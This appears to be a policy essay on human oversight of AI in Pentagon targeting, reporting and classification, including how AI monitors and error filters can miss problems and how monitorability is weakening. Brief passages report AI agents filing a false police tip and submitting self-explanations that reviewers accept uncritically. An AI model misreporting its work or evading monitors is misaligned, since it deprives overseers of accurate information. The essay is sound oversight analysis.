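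Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested how a robot's opinions affected simulated decisions to kill. More than 500 people, some students and the rest recruited online, briefly saw a series of aerial images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images without its mark and judged which it was. After hearing the robot's opinion, they could change their minds before choosing whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random, but people reversed their judgment in most of the cases where it disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. Some deference was reasonable, because the task was hard and nobody had told them that the opinions were random. They also had no other evidence to consult, whereas a real targeting analyst usually would.

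Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn (2024) ran the largest study in a security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then showed them advice from a human or an AI and let them change their answers. People with the least knowledge of AI tended to distrust it a little. Those who knew slightly more were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people with the most experience. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them worse at judging which AI recommendations to approve.

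Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) studied how people use a modern chatbot by giving 1,372 participants reasoning puzzles. In the first of their three experiments, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 when the chatbot was wrong. The pattern persisted under time pressure and when participants were paid for correct answers.

None of these experiments tested military staff choosing real targets. Such staff are trained and know that people may die, but they may also be exhausted and under orders to keep the target list full. The experiments make it likely that some approvals in war involve little scrutiny, but only records from the targeting cells could show what share.

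### Telling a check from a signature

Knowing that a human approved a strike is useful to a secretary of defense because somebody can then be held accountable, but it doesn't show whether that person had the time, evidence or authority to refuse. In June 2026 Gillibrand introduced a bill to keep human commanders in control of life-and-death targeting decisions. The strike on the school would apparently have complied with such a law if it required only a person's approval.

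Several records would tell him more, and software such as Maven could collect most of them automatically.

| Record | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of suggested targets that reviewers reject | Whether anyone ever says no | A low share may mean good suggestions or careless reviewers |
| Time spent on each decision, and whether the reviewer opened the evidence | Approvals too quick to be real checks | Staff may have done the work earlier, or left a file open unread |
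| Age of the evidence, and warnings overridden | Old intelligence behind a new strike | Too many trivial alerts teach people to ignore them all |
| Errors found after strikes | How often the whole process fails | Few errors appear if nobody looks for them |

The rejection rate is much more useful if staff know how many bad targets reviewers were given. Airports address the same problem by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage and counting how many the screeners notice. A targeting cell could plant false files in the same way and remove any that reviewers approve, long before they reach a launch crew.

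Suppose reviewers see 2,000 genuine suggestions in a month and 40 planted ones that they ought to reject. They reject 10 of the planted suggestions and 30 of the genuine ones. If those 30 rejections were all correct, and the planted suggestions were about as hard to spot as real errors, then reviewers caught about a quarter of the bad targets in both groups. The genuine suggestions would have included about 120 bad targets, and reviewers would have approved about 90 of them. Without the planted suggestions, the secretary would see only that reviewers had rejected 1.5% of the genuine ones, which he could take as a sign that Maven was working well.

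Overridden warnings may be the most valuable of these records because they exist before the strike. A briefing in February could have included one line giving the number of targets whose intelligence was more than, say, three years old. That number would not have identified the school, but it would have given Hegseth or Cooper a reason to order new pictures of those sites or postpone the strikes on them to the second day.

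Errors found later are the best test of the whole process. But in May, Cooper acknowledged that the Pentagon had not investigated public reports that American and Israeli strikes had hit 22 schools, according to *Gillibrand Presses The Pentagon On Cost Of Iran War* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). Analysts outside the command that ordered the strikes could examine a random sample.

Neither the American nor the Israeli military appears to have published any of these figures for an AI targeting system. Officials do announce how many targets they have hit. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The number of targets hit also does not show how well the approvals worked. The approvers at Central Command could refuse a target, but they could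 not slow the campaign or restore the nine people the civilian-harm team had lost. Those decisions belonged to senior officials, who would have needed the other figures to make them.

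## Whether AI makes supervision harder or easier

AI gives senior officials more to supervise and better means of supervising it. The software that speeds up a targeting cell, for example, can also record how long each approver looked at a file. Approval has weakened more than other forms of supervision so far, because it covers less than it used to.

### One approval, thousands of agents

Unlike a missile, a language model can serve many purposes, so an official who approves one has decided very little about how it will be used. The Pentagon's contracts allow a wide range of uses. Defense One (2026) interprets their "any lawful use" terms as holding AI to the same legal standard the department applies to force in general, and no higher one. Hegseth also wants faster "reciprocity", in which one part of the department accepts another's security approval, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth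 Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. This avoids duplicate security checks, but the second office may want to use the model for something the first never considered.

Staff can now also build their own tools on top of an approved model. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* invited all three million personnel to create custom AI assistants without coding experience and share them with their teams "for immediate deployment". A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2026) that personnel built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks. A supervisor who spent one minute reviewing each agent would need about 1,700 hours, nearly a working year.

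The number of agents exaggerates the problem. In April staff were using agents about 180,000 times a week, an average of less than twice per agent, and one popular agent may account for thousands of those uses. Most agents must have been idle. A supervisor could review the hundred busiest and make staff register any agent that handles personal data or intelligence, however seldom they use it. These figures come from an unclassified platform, and there is no public count for classified networks.

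### After the approval

Suppose a defence agency approves a model that summarises intercepted calls. In tests it sometimes garbled names, so analysts learned to check names against the recording. The supplier then releases a new version that gets names right but drops expressions of doubt, so "he may have the missiles" becomes "he has the missiles". Analysts keep checking names, and the approval file still contains the old test results.

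AI companies have a similar problem with their own coding agents. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes how researchers at Oxford and the research group SaferAI analysed public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When a company installs a new model, behaviour changes at once, but the automated monitor keeps applying rules written for the old model until somebody revises them. The researchers also found that one named role could allow temporary use of a model before an audit was complete, but no public document named anyone responsible for withdrawing it.

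The Pentagon's rules encourage frequent updates because Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new models is also a criterion for choosing suppliers, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Requiring a full new approval for each update would be a mistake, because updates also correct errors, and a slow process would keep a model with known faults in service.

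In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Nicholas Caputo (2026) proposes that civilian agencies keep a dossier on every important AI system, with its purpose, test results, monitoring plan, the officials responsible and a log of changes. An agency would record minor updates in the log, but for a "material" change it would have to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effect. A change could be material if it altered the system's decisions, the reasons for them, the people they affect or the system's basic design. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires a new review after some changes, but it doesn't cover most classified AI.

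A defence agency could apply this without missing the 30-day target. It could run the same 500 old intercepts through both versions of its model and have analysts read only the summaries that differ in substance. Analysts could review 10 such differences in a morning, but if there were 100, the official who approved the first version should be told. The agency would still have to choose the intercepts carefully, because a set without any uncertain speakers would not show whether the model leaves out speakers' doubts.

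### Work without a witness

People who carry out a task can object to it. A clerk who has to type the same innocent family's name into a watch list every week may eventually ask why. An AI agent doing the typing is unlikely to flag the problem unless its designers gave it a rule for such cases, and the clerk it replaced no longer sees the list. Ministers in the chain of command and independent inspectors both get much of their information from whistleblowers and worried subordinates like this clerk.

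Designers can make an agent stop and call for help under certain conditions, and fear for its career would not deter it. But its alerts can be wrong. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter recount in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. An inspector general who received hundreds of automated complaints a week would have to find out which were true.

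People who review an AI agent's work also tend to start from the agent's account of it. Help Net Security reports that coding agents submit their work with an explanation of what they did and why, and that reviewers are inclined to accept the stated purpose. A human subordinate's cover note has the same effect, but a reviewer can ask the subordinate's colleagues whether the note is true.

The House Armed Services Committee has published a proposal for the 2027 defence bill that would create a Pentagon programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. According to the lawyer Jacqueline Brown, it includes protected disclosures, but other details are vague. The protection would help an engineer who noticed a fault, but if no person was watching the process, someone would have to find the fault in the AI agent's records.

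How much those records reveal depends on the AI system's monitorability. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines this in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026 the institute's researchers reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. An official who approves an agent on the assumption that monitors will catch its mistakes should therefore have that assumption retested with each new model.

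### What a log can show

Software can record far more than people do. When an analyst asks a model a question, the system can save the question, the answer, the model's version and the documents it drew on. An inspector could then retrieve every case in which staff approved a name within 20 seconds, without relying on anyone's memory or honesty.

Under Pentagon software rules that took effect in September, suppliers of approved AI coding tools must let designated authorities audit and monitor how the tools are used, MeriTalk reports. The rules concern software development, so they do not give inspectors the same access to a tool that summarises intelligence.

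AI can also review the logs. OpenAI uses a frontier model to review about 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents, usually about 30 minutes after the event, according to Help Net Security. Human inspectors could not cover nearly everything an organisation does. Anthropic filters in layers, and people there read roughly thirty summaries a week. But a review that comes half an hour later, or after staff have adopted the agent's code, can only help limit the damage. That delay would be harmless for a budget memo, but the review would come too late to stop a missile strike.

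Secrecy makes a complete search harder. Access to a special access programme's logs should be as restricted as access to the programme itself, so an AI tool that searched every programme's logs would need access that only a handful of people now have. It would also be a very attractive target for spies. It would be safer to keep a search tool inside each programme and send out only counts, such as the number of overridden warnings. A secretary could compare the counts, but nobody could spot a pattern that appeared only in two programmes' combined files.

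A log does not show whether an answer was true. If a model mistranslates an intercepted call and the analyst accepts the translation, the log contains a question, a fluent answer and an approval. To find the error, someone who speaks the language has to listen to the call.

### More attention for Congress, if it wants it

Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins who first posted the article in February 2026, thinks AI could also help legislators. He calls it an "attention multiplier" and suggests putting the records behind major regulations into a database that congressional staff could question in plain language. They might ask which assumptions drive a cost estimate, or what the agency would have concluded under different assumptions. The system could also alert a member of Congress to a decision on a subject she follows before she learned of it from an interest group or a lawsuit.

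He cautions that "none of this substitutes for congressional will." Legislators may avoid oversight because it hurts them politically, or because they would rather blame an agency later. AI might have eased the workload that Mike Rogers complained of during the Iran war, but Rogers had also said he was not looking for such detail.

Caputo's proposal is about civilian agencies, which usually compile records because they expect court challenges. A committee that wanted to question a secret targeting system in this way would need the tool on a classified network, cleared staff to use it, and the underlying test results and logs. The executive could withhold any of these. It might also offer its own tool, and Caputo warns that an agency could design an AI explainer to emphasise benefits and play down drawbacks without saying anything false. He proposes that Congress's own support bodies, such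 as GAO, develop the tools for legislators, but GAO has limited access to the intelligence agencies.

### Five hours in place of 200

The Pentagon already uses AI to write reports that Congress reads. In June 2026 Under Secretary Emil Michael described how staff could load the relevant papers into GenAI.mil and have it draft, in five hours, an annual report that would "otherwise take 200 hours of staffing time." He gave this as an example and did not present it as a measurement, according to the transcript of the Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026).

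The burden he wants to lighten is real. According to GAO's *Defense Management* (2022), Congress placed 513 new reporting requirements on the Pentagon in the 2000 fiscal year and 1,429 in 2020. Meeting those 1,429 would occupy about 160 people for a year if each report took 200 hours, but only four people if each took five. Nobody outside the department can check either estimate of the hours per report, and perhaps nobody inside it can, because GAO found that the Pentagon had little data on how long each step of a report takes. In 2022 GAO recommended that the Pentagon collect such data, and the recommendation is still open.

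Faster drafting might not make reports much more punctual. Officials told GAO that the office in charge took as long as three to six months to identify the requirements and assign them before drafting began.

Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, said he asked a short-staffed team to produce a report with GenAI.mil, and a week later they told him it was "the best report we’ve written in the past five years". Rogelberg (2026) notes in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that he did not specify the report and that the Pentagon did not respond to her request for comment. The report's readers in Congress have not publicly given an opinion of it either. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Glassman linked the use of AI to the loss of "some really, really good people" from the workforce. An AI draft may well be better than what a depleted team could write alone, but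 the team will also have fewer people who can tell when a confidently worded paragraph is wrong.

At the Hudson Institute, Michael was asked about such errors. He said that 50,000 people had taken an hour's training and that he thought "we're okay", at least for ordinary office work. GenAI.mil reminds users to double-check everything it produces, according to Joint Base San Antonio in Texas. Five hours could be enough to check a short report against its sources, but noticing what the sources leave out is much harder.

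Suppose Congress requires a yearly report on an intelligence agency's translation software, which the agency's documents describe as 95% accurate. An official writing the report herself would probably call the analysts who use the software, and might learn that the testers used clear recordings and that analysts have stopped using it for one dialect. If a model drafts the report from the documents instead, it repeats the 95% figure, and the official finds no mistake when she checks the draft against those documents. A committee aide then asks another model for a half-page summary, which includes the same figure. Congress gets its report on time, but neither the official nor the aide learns that analysts don't use the software for that dialect.

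Much of the 200 hours is presumably spent formatting, assembling old text and chasing signatures, and Congress loses nothing if software does that. The telephone calls might take ten hours. An agency could use AI for the rest and require the official who signs the report to say whom she spoke to. Congress could also ask for the test data alongside the prose, which would give its staff something better to question than a summary of a summary. The Department of Defense's own *Report on Reports* (2023) supports this, calling timely and accurate information vital to Congress's oversight.

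### Software that helps decide what is secret

AI may soon affect which documents overseers can see. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg gave the Pentagon six months to start a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. DefenseScoop reports that if the trial succeeds, the system is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. Until now, specially designated officials have made those decisions. The quoted phrase could describe a catalogue of officials' decisions for staff to consult, or software that makes many of the decisions itself.

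The existing system is bad enough to justify a trial of AI. According to an Air Force notice, hundreds of officials classify information with outdated tools, make many errors and often classify too much. The Pentagon has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At two minutes a page, reading it would take about 4.7 million hours, or a year's work for 2,600 people. If AI correctly cleared even part of it, auditors, legislators and eventually the public could read documents that don't need to be secret.

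Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce misclassification but might also produce it faster. An error rate of 1% would put the wrong marking on 1.4 million pages of the backlog. A commander will complain if the software releases a real secret, but the people who would object to it keeping an embarrassing audit secret do not know the audit exists. Engineers who responded only to complaints would therefore gradually make the system more secretive. To prevent this, the Pentagon could have reviewers examine a random selection of the pages it keeps classified, as well as those it proposes to release.

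### Fifty files out of 10,000

Random selection matters for any AI filter that decides what a busy official reads. Suppose an agency's staff make 10,000 decisions in a month with a model's help, all of them logged. An AI filter searches the log for serious errors and passes the 50 most suspicious cases to the agency's head. At ten minutes each, she can read them in a little over eight hours.

Suppose also that 100 of the 10,000 decisions are seriously wrong, and that the filter misses 60% of those. She knows neither number.

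| | Wrong decisions | Sound decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter passes to the agency head | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Filter holds back | 60 | 9,890 | 9,950 |
| All decisions | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The filter looks excellent to her because four out of five cases it sends her are real errors. It lets her correct 40 mistakes she would otherwise never have found. But 60 of the 9,950 decisions she never sees are also wrong, and she could not find those by reading her 50 files more carefully.

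If her staff also rechecked 500 of the held-back decisions, chosen at random, they would find three errors on average and have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. At ten minutes a case, the work would take some 83 hours, or about a week for two people. If they found three errors, their best estimate would be 60 among all the held-back decisions, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 170. Even 12 would mean that the filter was missing nearly a quarter of the errors. A sample of only 50 would probably mislead her, because about three times in four it would contain no errors.

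An update could make the filter worse while the agency seemed to improve. If a new version caught only 20 of the 100 errors and filled the other 30 places with sound decisions, the agency head would see half as many mistakes as the month before. The random sample would turn up about four errors instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To detect the change, her staff would need to test both versions on the same set of decisions known to be wrong. With 50 such decisions, the old filter would catch about 20 and the new one about 10.

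The people who recheck decisions should not know which ones the filter did not flag, because automation bias would incline them to agree with it. Staff can hide this by mixing in some flagged cases. The checkers also need evidence from outside the system, such as the original recording. A second AI model is a poor substitute if it misses the same kinds of cases as the first. An inspector general would be better suited to draw the sample than the office that runs the filter, which has a reason to leave out embarrassing cases.
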